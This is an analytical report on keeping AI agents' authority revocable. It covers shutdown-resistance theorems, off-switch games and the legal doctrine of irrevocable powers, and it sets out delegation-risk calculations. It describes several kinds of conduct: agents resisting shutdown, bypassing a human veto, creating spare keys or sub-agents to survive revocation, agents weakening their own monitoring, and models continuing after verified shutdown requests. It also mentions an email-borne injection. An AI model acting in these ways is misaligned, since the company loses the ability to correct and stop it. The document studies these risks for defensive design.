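Unlike the off-switch game, Thornley's paper doesn't assume that the agent is working for the human. Its agents may simply prefer some outcomes, in the sense that they reliably choose them over others, and they needn't treat a human's decision as evidence about what to do.

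Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to. These choices differ only in the probability that someone presses the button. Under six conditions, one of which is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably choose to prevent the press. An agent that prefers to shut down will try to cause it.

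An agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would be safest, but Thornley's second theorem shows that useful agents will rarely be like this. Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It can have a short or a long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can compare any two outcomes consistently, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

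The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent will sometimes give up a little now for more later. For example, a reasonably patient agent might prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. Thornley shows that the same agent would give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to stay running.

Developers could try to train agents to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because an agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference it encountered in training. The agent might also find an opportunity valuable enough to outweigh the trained dislike.

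In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that Thornley leaves out the effect of being asked to stop. A shutdown request is evidence that carrying on could do serious harm, so an agent that cares about harm should become more willing to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes may also prefer a history in which it obeys. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

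This is a good reply if the agent cares about people's wishes, which Thornley's argument doesn't assume. Thorstad accepts that an agent that cares little about them could still resist, but thinks that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show why agents would care so little, even after an emphatic warning. Thorstad is discussing existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, while a company worried about its customer list also needs protection from agents whose lack of concern is much less severe.

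Training may also favour corrigibility more than the theorems suggest. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's argument that corrigibility is a "broad basin". If developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, an agent that starts out roughly corrigible may tend to become more so. According to the paper, no existing result settles whether the argument is right.

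#### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Thornley's own solution drops the condition that an agent can compare any two outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers five facts to four if it would shut down at the same time in both cases. It chooses at random between a short life and a long one, however many facts each contains.

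With some further conditions, the agent then behaves as though it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, so it has no reason to spend resources on staying switched on. This would hold even if its other goals were bad, and developers would not have to teach it the complicated idea of "resisting shutdown". To train the agent, developers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices.

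The method has worked with simple agents in small games, but Thorstad objects that it makes agents give up rewards, when often they should stay on to finish useful work. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The longer game offers more coins, yet the trained agent chooses at random between the two. Its loss can grow without limit as the longer game becomes more valuable.

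Thornley's condition also leaves a gap for revocation. If the company revokes the release agent's mail token, the agent may keep running for just as long but be able to do less. By Thornley's definition, its lives with and without the token have the same length, so it may still prefer to keep the token. Thornley mentions a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to apply the same kind of condition to other sets of situations, which could help. Designers might train an agent to have no preference about when it loses a credential, though they would have to decide which losses count.

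### What if the agent knows something the human doesn't?

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the assumptions that the human is rational and that the agent shares the human's goals. It drops only the assumption that the human knows everything the agent knows. The best plan can then involve the agent acting without permission, even though it shares the human's goals.

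In their main example, an agent has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Refusing to run the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
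| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human can't tell which type of code the agent has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the human agrees. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1.

The agent and the human do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows from a request that the code is modern, and the average becomes (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75. The agent bypasses the human's veto half the time, even though it has no selfish motive and the human makes no mistakes.

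A natural remedy is to have the agent report what it knows. In this example, a full report would let the human run the code in exactly the two good cases, for an average of 2, and the agent could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that if an agent can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss.

Partial reports are less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the agent one extra message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks if the human knows only the version's first digit. If the human knows the full number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type of code without asking. This plan raises the average result from 1 to 1.33 but gives the human fewer chances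 to refuse.

A company can respond by requiring the agent to ask even when asking lowers the average result. In the file example, this rule lowers it by 0.75 per decision. That loss could be reasonable, because the calculation assumes that the agent has the right goals, and the company wants a veto partly in case it doesn't. The company can reduce the loss by making sure that approval requests contain the facts that matter. In the software release example, the manager should learn from the request that the fix came from a stranger's bug report.

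### Turning revocable authority into lasting authority

An agent doesn't have to block a revocation if it already has another way in. The release agent could do this in several ways, depending on its permissions:

- It creates a new API key or user account, which keeps working after the company revokes the token used to create it.
- It adds another workflow to the list that npm trusts to publish the package.
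- It delegates to a sub-agent with a token that the company doesn't know about or can't cancel.
- It schedules a job that will run later under a different program's authority.

Thornley lists similar ways an agent could evade a shutdown button, such as copying itself to new servers, enlisting other agents, and creating versions of itself that ignore the button.

How much an agent gains from a spare credential depends on why it is acting. Suppose an agent with a fixed goal values publishing the release at 10 and sees a 20% chance that the company will revoke its token first. A spare credential that is sure to work after the revocation is worth 2 to the agent, so it would give up anything worth less than 2 to get one. The agent in the off-switch example gains nothing from a spare if the human's vetoes are reliable, because after a veto it knows that the action is worth −10 and would not carry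 it out by another route.

An agent can also extend its authority without thinking about revocation. Suppose its token keeps expiring halfway through a long test. It might create a permanent key to finish the job, as a busy engineer might. OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission, so it is quite plausible that an agent would misread its instructions in this way too. The agent would still have stopped if asked, but the company now has a key that works for anyone who finds it.

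This is why Soares and colleagues include new agents in their definition. One reply to the worry about delegation is that an exact copy of a corrigible agent should also be corrigible, and that the agent would find it hard to make an altered copy without losing control of it. This reply applies only to copies, but agents often hand work to different models run by other companies, and the original agent may know nothing about how those models respond to correction.

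### Would a penalty for side effects help?

Some researchers have tried to make agents avoid unnecessary changes to the world, so that designers don't have to list every harmful one. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. An agent that breaks a vase is penalised because it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole.

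Let *R*(*x*, *s*) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from situation *x* to situation *s*. If *x* is the present situation, *b* is the one that would have resulted from inaction, and there are *n* possible situations, the penalty is:

*d* = (1/*n*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0)

The sum covers every situation *s*, so it would penalise the release agent for deleting the only copy of a database. It would hardly penalise the agent for creating a spare key, because the agent can delete the key and return to the earlier situation.

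The measure also ignores anything that becomes easier to reach. Suppose there are four possible situations. If the agent does nothing, the company revokes its token and the agent can reach only one of them. With a spare key, it can still reach all four. The difference is 0 for the situation it can reach either way and −1 for each of the other three. The formula replaces the negative numbers with 0, so an agent that has just escaped revocation receives no penalty.

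Attainable utility preservation, a related method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalizes an action for how much it increases or decreases the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. A similar rule in the example would give a penalty of 3/4. This method suits the problem better because a credential that survives revocation increases what the agent can do. But unless the designers adjust it carefully, it would also discourage the agent from accepting access it needs for its work.

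Both methods measure what the agent can do, but for revocation, measuring what the company can do would make more sense. Once the agent creates a hidden key, the company can no longer cut off all of the agent's access until it finds the key. A penalty for reducing the principal's options would apply directly to that loss. However, calculating the penalty would require a fairly complete record of who holds which credentials, and a company with that record could use it to revoke the keys.

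Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties also applies here. If the agent still benefits from keeping its access, it has a reason to look for ways to keep it that the measure misses.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Both companies want models to accept human oversight, but they give different reasons.

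OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to make models useful while preventing serious harm. It tells them not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating credentials. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want models to pursue this goal independently. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasons that if models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

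In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI, 2026). The updated version says a model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of what they value. This is fairly close to the off-switch game, in which the human's choice matters because it shows what the human values.

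Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives human oversight priority over the model's broader ethical judgement during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist correction or shutdown through deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic doesn't want this priority to depend on Claude being unsure of its own judgement. In the off-switch game, a confident agent that expects human mistakes may bypass the human, so Anthropic is asking for deference where the game provides no reason for it.

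The companies give more similar advice on irreversible acts. In its 2025 edition, OpenAI told models to limit side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse. Anthropic asks Claude to be particularly careful with potentially destructive actions, and suggests that the best time to stop and ask is usually just before taking one. Asking helps most when the model also tells the person what it knows, as Garber and colleagues' example shows.

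Neither document can guarantee how a trained model will behave. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven recent models obeyed the great majority of shutdown requests whose source they could verify. None obeyed all of them, and some models carried on after confirming that a request was genuine.

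## When is irrevocable authority worth granting?

A principal that can't be sure its agent will stop when asked has good reason to keep every grant of authority revocable. But other people may depend on a grant. A supplier wants to know that it will still be paid once it has done the work, and customers may suffer if someone cuts off an agent while it is moving their records. These are serious reasons not to let a principal withdraw authority at will, though they usually justify something much narrower than a permanent grant.

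### Promises that the principal can't take back

Suppose a travel agency charges €300 to have its AI agent arrange a family's trip, and the work costs the agency €200. If the agency thinks there is a 40% chance that the family will withdraw the payment afterwards, it expects to receive 0.6 × 300 = €180, so it turns down the job. If the family can't withdraw the payment, the agency makes €100. A family that values the service at €400 also gains €100, so it benefits from giving up the option to withdraw.

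In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes the idea that people can sometimes influence an opponent only if they can first bind themselves. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper (2005) on his work gives the examples of a general who burns the bridges behind his army to convince the enemy that the army won't retreat, and a firm's owners, who may profit by sending a manager with limited powers to negotiate. An AI agent booking a hotel for a family could play the manager's part. If its credential allows at most €900, and the hotel knows that the family can't quickly raise the limit, the agent can credibly refuse to pay more, so the family commits itself by giving the agent less authority.

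*The Agent Economy (2026)* argues that agents especially need binding commitments because agents can't be sued and lose little by breaking a contract. It recommends smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold a payment until set conditions are met. One agent deposits the money, the other submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished the work, and the program checks the proof and pays.

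A supplier can often sue the person or company behind an agent. For a well-known company, that threat and the risk to its reputation may make an ordinary promise credible enough. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done, is more useful between strangers or for sums too small to justify a lawsuit.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) design an escrow for a trip like this one. A program called the Airlock holds the family's €300 and controls every tool the agency's agent can use. The Airlock refuses any action unless the agent supplies a valid mathematical proof that the action obeys the contract. The agent can commit up to €2,000 for bookings, separate from the escrow. It can book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model both sides chose at signing, and it can send the family's passport only to the consulate.

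In the example session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. The Airlock also blocks the agent when a malicious email leads it to try sending the passport to another address, and when it tries to collect its fee before the consulate has granted the visa. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without requiring the family's approval.

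Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's rules hold whatever the agent does, as long as the Airlock works and its descriptions of the tools are accurate. They acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't help if the rules themselves are wrong. If flattering photos lead the rating model to overrate a bad hotel, the agent can book it and still collect its fee.

The family has bound itself to pay €300 on certain conditions, within a fixed period. Giving the agency a copy of a plain wallet key would bind the family too, but it would put the whole account at risk. A need to commit can therefore justify an irrevocable payment, but it seldom requires giving an agent irrevocable access.

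### What the law treats as irrevocable

Courts drew a similar distinction long before AI agents existed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says that a principal can revoke an agent's authority even after agreeing not to, although the agent may then have a claim for breach of contract. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

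The main exception to the rule that authority can be revoked is a power given as security. Someone holds such a power for their own benefit or a third party's, to protect a property right or make sure another person performs a duty. For example, a lender might hold the power to sell a borrower's ship if the borrower doesn't repay a loan. If the borrower could revoke that power, it would be worthless just when the lender needed it.

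The leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823). In 1820, Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt, and later another $700. As security, he gave Hunt powers of attorney to sell Rousmanier's shares in two ships. A lawyer had advised that these were as good as a mortgage and would avoid having to change the ships' papers. Rousmanier died insolvent that May, having repaid only $200, and his administrators forbade Hunt to sell the shares.

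Chief Justice Marshall held that Rousmanier, while alive, could not have revoked Hunt's powers to sell the ships, because they secured a loan. But the powers ended at Rousmanier's death, since Hunt would have had to sell the ships in the name of someone who had died. They would have survived only if they had been "coupled with an interest", meaning that Hunt also had a property right in the ships themselves and not just a right to the money from selling them.

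The modern Restatement gives lenders more protection. A power given as security survives its creator's death if the duty it secures also survives, so Hunt would probably have kept the right to sell. The power still ends when the borrower repays the debt or the lender gives up the power.

Judges remain wary of irrevocable powers, including irrevocable proxies, which let someone else vote an owner's shares. An owner who grants one gives up the oversight that comes with being able to cancel it, so Delaware law requires plain wording and a proxyholder with a sufficient interest. By that standard, the release agent has no case for irrevocable publishing rights, because it has no interest of its own to protect. A lender or supplier that relies on the agent might have such an interest.

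### Apparent authority after revocation

A principal may still be bound by what its agent does after a successful revocation. Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent, but apparent authority depends on what a third party reasonably believes because of something the principal has said or done.

Suppose a human purchasing manager has ordered paper from the same supplier every month. The company dismisses the manager at 2:00 without telling the supplier, and the manager orders more paper at 2:10. The company may have to pay for it, because it could have warned the supplier, who had no way of knowing about the dismissal. Under the Restatement, apparent authority lasts until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the manager still acts for the company. Section 2356 of the California Civil Code similarly makes a good-faith transaction binding if the other party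 didn't actually know of the revocation.

It is less clear how this applies to AI agents. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's sole Reporter (lead drafter). DeMott regards an AI agent as a tool of the people who make and use it. It isn't an agent in the legal sense, because agency is a relationship between two persons, and software has no legal capacity. DeMott still thinks apparent authority could be a basis for liability when someone presents such a tool as acting for them.

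Mik doubts that the doctrine is necessary, since the user of a tool can be liable for its actions anyway. The doctrine also requires the third party to see the agent and its principal as separate, but a customer talking to a shop's bot may think of both as the shop. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. When two AI agents deal with each other, it is even harder to tell what either side reasonably believed.

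On either view, a company that revokes its purchasing agent's tokens should tell its suppliers. A supplier that looks up a token and finds it revoked could hardly claim it still believed the agent had authority. A supplier that accepts a self-contained token has a better argument, because the company gave its agent a credential that still looks valid after revocation. How a court would treat that argument is uncertain.

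### Stopping halfway

Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database in batches, copying each batch and then deleting it from the old one. If the company revokes the agent's access halfway through, half the records are in each database, and a program that reads only one will miss the rest. A purchase can go wrong similarly if the company revokes access after the agent has paid but before it has submitted the delivery details.

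Zhou and Zhang explain why the usual fixes for interrupted transactions don't always work for agents. A service can recognise a repeated request if it carries the same identifier as the first. But after a timeout, an agent may change the amount, split the purchase in two or switch to another tool, so the service can't tell that the agent is retrying the same purchase. Until someone learns what happened to the first request, the company has to treat the item as possibly bought.

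The company could instead ask the agent to stop in an orderly way. *ForesightSafety-SAGE (2026)*, a framework for testing agents, counts an interruption as safe if the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels its queued operations, saves its place, reports that it has paused, and waits for permission to resume. Agents may not do this reliably. *When Users Change Their Mind (2026)* tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions, or failed to reconcile what they had already done with what the user now wanted.

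Whether to let an agent finish depends partly on why the company wants to stop it. Suppose stopping the migration would cost $2,000 in repairs, while finishing would cost nothing if the agent is sound but $50,000 if an attacker is controlling it. Finishing has the lower expected cost only if the chance of an attack is below 2,000 ÷ 50,000, or 4%. After finding a prompt injection, the company could hardly be confident that the chance is that low. If the agent's access were narrow enough to limit the harm to $5,000, the threshold would be 40%.

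The company can avoid much of this dilemma by designing the migration differently. If the agent copies all the records and someone checks them before anything is deleted, the old database remains usable whenever the agent stops. Where that isn't possible, the company can revoke the agent's access immediately and have an ordinary program finish or reverse the current batch, so that the work doesn't depend on an agent the company no longer trusts.

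### Misuse of the power to revoke

Anyone who can revoke an agent's authority can also shut down legitimate work. In the draft on global token revocation, Parecki calls this a new opportunity for denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unusable. Parecki recommends restricting the credential to revocation requests and letting each login provider revoke only its own users' tokens. The provider should preferably sign each request so that it works once and expires after about five minutes. A mass revocation would probably be obvious in the logs, but only after the agents had stopped.

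A legitimate business can also use revocation against an agent whose user wants it to continue. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser whose assistant can shop for users. Amazon withdrew Perplexity's permission to access its site. In March 2026, a federal district court barred the assistant from shopping on Amazon, holding that the users' consent was not enough once Amazon had revoked its permission.

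An appeals court lifted the ban in August. It found that the assistant ran in the browser on the user's computer, so the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. The court did not decide whether the answer would differ if the provider had more control over the agent, which matters because many agents now run on their providers' servers.

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) argues that a website should not be able to expose an agent's maker to liability under federal hacking law just by objecting to the agent. Wu wants courts to presume that an agent has its user's access rights while carrying out the user's task. Wu points out that Amazon has its own agent that buys from other retailers' sites. But websites need to protect themselves from fraud and attacks, and Wu accepts that they can close accounts, block automated traffic and sue for breach of contract.

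An irrevocable grant would prevent a hostile revoker from disrupting an agent's good work, but the principal would also be unable to stop the agent if it were hostile. Dividing the power to revoke seems better. For example, a company could let any security engineer suspend an agent for an hour but require a second person's approval to end its grant. The company would then lose an hour of work to a false alarm, but could still respond immediately to a real attack.

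### Bounded irrevocability

A principal can often give others enough assurance by making only a small grant of authority irrevocable. This is worth doing if someone else needs the assurance and the principal can withstand the largest possible loss.

| Arrangement | What the principal can't withdraw | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-term lease** | Access until a set time | What the agent can do in that time |
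| **Capped escrow** | The deposit, while the other side can still earn it | The amount deposited |
| **Single-use reservation** | Permission for one specified action | The harm that action can do |
| **Notice period** | Access for a set time after giving notice | What the agent may do during the notice |

A lease needs more than an end date, because an agent can spend a lot of money in an hour. A reservation can also enforce a limit that agents share. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants one item, but two agents each have permission to buy one. If the first agent has to reserve the purchase, the second can't buy another.

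*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* recommends binding devices such as smart contracts, but it also recommends human approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment. For high-value deals, it suggests cancellation periods in which either side could contest the agreement, though people would resolve disputes only at human speed.

#### A worked example

Suppose the family signs the travel contract on June 1. It has 30 days to run, with up to €2,000 for bookings, including fees, and a separate escrow of €300. The family can't cancel early, and none of the bookings is refundable. The most it can lose is:

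2,000 + 300 = €2,300

The family loses this much if the agent spends the whole budget and completes the work, but the family no longer wants the trip. If the consulate refuses the visa or the 30 days run out first, the Airlock returns the escrow, so the family loses at most €2,000. The family could reduce that maximum to €500 by letting the agent commit only €500 until the consulate grants the visa, though hotel prices might rise in the meantime.

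Alternatively, the contract could let the family withdraw at two days' notice. During those two days, the agent could commit no more than €300. The agency would earn the escrow in steps of €100 for each confirmed night, so the family couldn't avoid the whole fee by withdrawing just before the end. If the family gives notice on June 10, after the first night has cost €900, the most it can lose is:

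900 + 300 + 300 = €1,500

This assumes that the agent books both remaining nights during the notice period. The right to withdraw therefore saves the family at least €800 compared with the worst case under the original contract. But the agency could lose up to €200 of its fee, so it might reasonably charge more.

These limits apply only to money. The family can decide how much it is willing to lose on hotels, but a spending cap or deadline won't restrict what someone could do with a copy of a family member's passport.

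## Which actions should never be delegated to an agent?

A principal can let an agent make mistakes that are easy to fix. It needs to be more careful with actions that nobody can undo, and most careful with a small group of actions that would weaken its ability to stop or repair whatever the agent does next. Few actions need an outright ban. For many others, a fresh approval, a cap or a delay is enough.

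### What can be undone?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides agents' actions into five Reversibility Classes, based on what someone could restore after the action succeeds.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone | Reading the code |
| **R1, restorable** | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file that has a saved copy |
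| **R2, compensable** | A known further step that reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Booking a room with a small cancellation fee |
| **R3, hard to recover** | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Changing who has access to an account |
| **R4, irreversible** | Nothing works | Never act autonomously | Emailing customers |

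Even R4 isn't a complete ban, because a person can still authorise the action explicitly.

To count as R1, an action has to meet three conditions:

1. The company has a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. The principal can restore that state with the authority it already has, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

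A public post fails the last condition as soon as a stranger reads it, even if the company can delete it a minute later.

Restoring the earlier state can also do new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all four versions of the test. Merging the two texts preserved it, but when both edits affected the same line, the program left the file unchanged. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also destroyed a row added to it later. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so simply comparing the two states would not have revealed the loss.

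The same action can belong in different classes on different systems. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A company therefore has to test an undo command under the conditions in which the agent will work, because the command's existence doesn't guarantee recovery.

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0, which left 203 tools that change something, and they rated 115 of those as irreversible (R4). These counts cover available tools, not how often agents use them, and the labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. For 139 of these ratings, Sufi approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. The review doesn't establish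 which labels are right, but it shows that the definitions leave room for disagreement, such as over whether an automatic notification to outsiders counts as a disclosure.

### Is an email compensable or irreversible?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, proposed a simpler classification in April 2026, for users who change their minds while an agent is working. Their four classes are idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. (The word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect, which is also true of deleting a file.)

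Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's flexibility depends on what it has already done. If new instructions conflict with a compensable action, someone has to pay for the compensation. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy them. Both results follow from the definitions, and they imply that a better model can't reduce these problems once the agent has acted. A company can avoid some of them, though, by choosing tools with an undo function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

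The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent message compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because the recipient has already received it. Treating the message as compensable is reasonable when an agent is deciding how to continue after a change of plan. The R4 classification is safer for deciding whether the agent should send the message without asking, since a correction can't undo the disclosure of a customer list to a competitor.

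Zhai and colleagues also measure how adaptable a task is by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. If five of the release agent's eight tools qualify, the ratio is 5/8. They infer that at least 3/8 of its actions, or 75 out of 200, will have unavoidable costs. That would follow only if the agent used its tools about equally often. In practice, it might read and edit files 197 times, then sign once, publish once and send one mailing. The ratio also doesn't measure how much harm each action could do.

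### A test for delegation

Reversibility alone doesn't determine what to delegate. A birthday greeting is irreversible but nearly harmless, while a bad change to a payroll file could be serious even if the company restores the file the next day. A fuller test uses four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, through the agent's own error or because someone has misled it.
- *L* is the loss if the action takes effect and nobody repairs it.
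- *s* is the probability of stopping a wrong action before its commit point.
- *r* is the share of the loss that recovery or compensation makes good.

The expected loss from one action is then:

*p* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*) × *L*

Delegating an action is worthwhile on average if the expected loss is less than what the agent saves. Requiring approval makes sense when it reduces the expected loss by more than the cost of the approver's time.

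Expected loss can be a poor guide when the possible loss is very large. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $10,000, but a company that would go bankrupt shouldn't treat that risk as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000. The principal should therefore also limit the worst unrecovered loss, especially if it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

A clean record also can't prove that *p* is tiny. If an agent has completed *n* independent actions without an error, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A thousand clean releases therefore show only that the rate is probably below about 0.3%, and even that bound may not hold if an attacker writes the bug report.

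If an action fails the test, the principal can choose how strict to be. "Never" means the agent can't reach any credential that permits the action, and no approval during the task can give it access. "Only with fresh approval" means a person agrees to the exact action shortly before the commit point. Under a cap, the agent can act alone up to a fixed amount. A delay leaves time to cancel the action, and requiring two approvers stops one careless or dishonest person from authorising it alone.

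#### The software release

The invented figures below show how the answer can differ between steps of the same task. Each step is assumed to have a 2% chance of being wrong, because the bug report came from a stranger.

| Step | *L* | *s* | *r* | Expected loss | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | $5,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $1 | The agent acts alone on its own branch |
| Test the fix | $5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $25 | The agent acts alone on isolated machines |
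| Sign the release | $500,000 | 0.9 | 0.2 | $800 | Fresh approval for one exact file |
| Publish it | $500,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | $7,200 | Fresh approval for the staged release |
| Email customers | $100,000 | 0 | 0.1 | $1,800 | Fresh approval, then a small first batch and a delay |

The test machines need to be isolated because an otherwise harmless test with internet access could send the company's code to an outsider, which can't be undone. Signing has a lower expected loss than publishing because the company can still withhold a signed file. One approval can cover both steps if it names the exact file and version.

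If approval raises the chance of stopping a bad publication from 10% to 80%, the expected loss falls from $7,200 to $1,600. That is easily worth a few minutes of the release manager's time. Even if *p* were 0.1% instead of 2%, approval would reduce the expected loss by $280 per release.

Suppose the company sends the email to 1% of its customers, then waits an hour before sending the rest. If the wait reveals 60% of bad messages, and the loss is proportional to the number sent, the expected loss falls from $1,800 to about $730. Approving the text first would reduce it further.

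People seem to want to approve this kind of step. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor and 2.40 for checking which file to submit for a grade, though the researchers considered the file check the task with the highest stakes. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have paused for a review.

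The study doesn't prove that irreversibility caused the difference. The agent only identified the file to submit, so the student could still check it, whereas the email reached a professor straight away. The group was also small and technically experienced. But the group's answers fit the test well, since a serious error is less worrying when someone can still catch it.

### Actions that weaken later control

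Switching off a log loses no money by itself, so judging it as a single action makes it look safe. Its cost comes later. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 error. The company stops half of these errors in time and recovers 80% of the loss from the rest:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $10,000

If the agent first disables the monitoring and deletes the backups, *s* and *r* both fall to 0, and the expected loss rises by $90,000 to $100,000, even if the agent meant no harm. The company therefore has good reason to treat attacks on its controls differently from other mistakes.

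An agent may ask for more authority but should never approve its own request. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, suggests "meta-permissions" that limit which permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent whose job is to manage employees' access must be able to grant some permissions, so the rule can bar it only from granting them to itself, its sub-agents and any account whose credentials it can read. Renewing a token doesn't extend the agent's authority if the principal has already set an end date for the whole grant.

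**An agent should never be able to disable revocation or logs.** The release agent doesn't need this power, and OpenAI's experience with weakened monitoring shows that an agent may use it while following routine instructions. When the company needs to update its logging software, an agent can write the update, but a person should install it using a credential that the agent can't reach. An ordinary program can delete old logs on a fixed schedule.

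**Holding the only recovery key.** A recovery key restores access to a system or its data when the usual method fails. If an agent has the only copy, the company could lose the key through a server failure, without any misconduct, and can't shut down the agent without risking its own access. A ban has almost no downside because a person can keep another copy offline.

An agent should never be able to delete the only backups on its own. It can delete an old backup if a separate program has confirmed that a newer one works and the agent has no access to the newer one. A company can't always keep a last copy, because EU data protection law sometimes requires it to erase a person's data. In those cases, requiring two approvers and a delay is more practical than banning the deletion outright.

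### Nuclear weapons and other lethal force

The decision to use nuclear weapons fails every part of the test. The loss would be enormous, nobody could reverse it, and it would fall mostly on people who had no say. Nobody could safely collect a long record of correct decisions either.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. But the statement isn't a treaty, so a later leader could abandon it without breaking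 one.

It also covers only the final decision. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and AI could change how they process, verify and present information. A president could therefore keep the decision but depend on software for nearly everything they know about an attack.

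Human control is more useful when people have independent evidence. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in which computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. (The paper dates this to 1980, though the news story it cites concerns an alarm in 1979.) An officer who could see only the faulty display would have been much less likely to stop a mistake.

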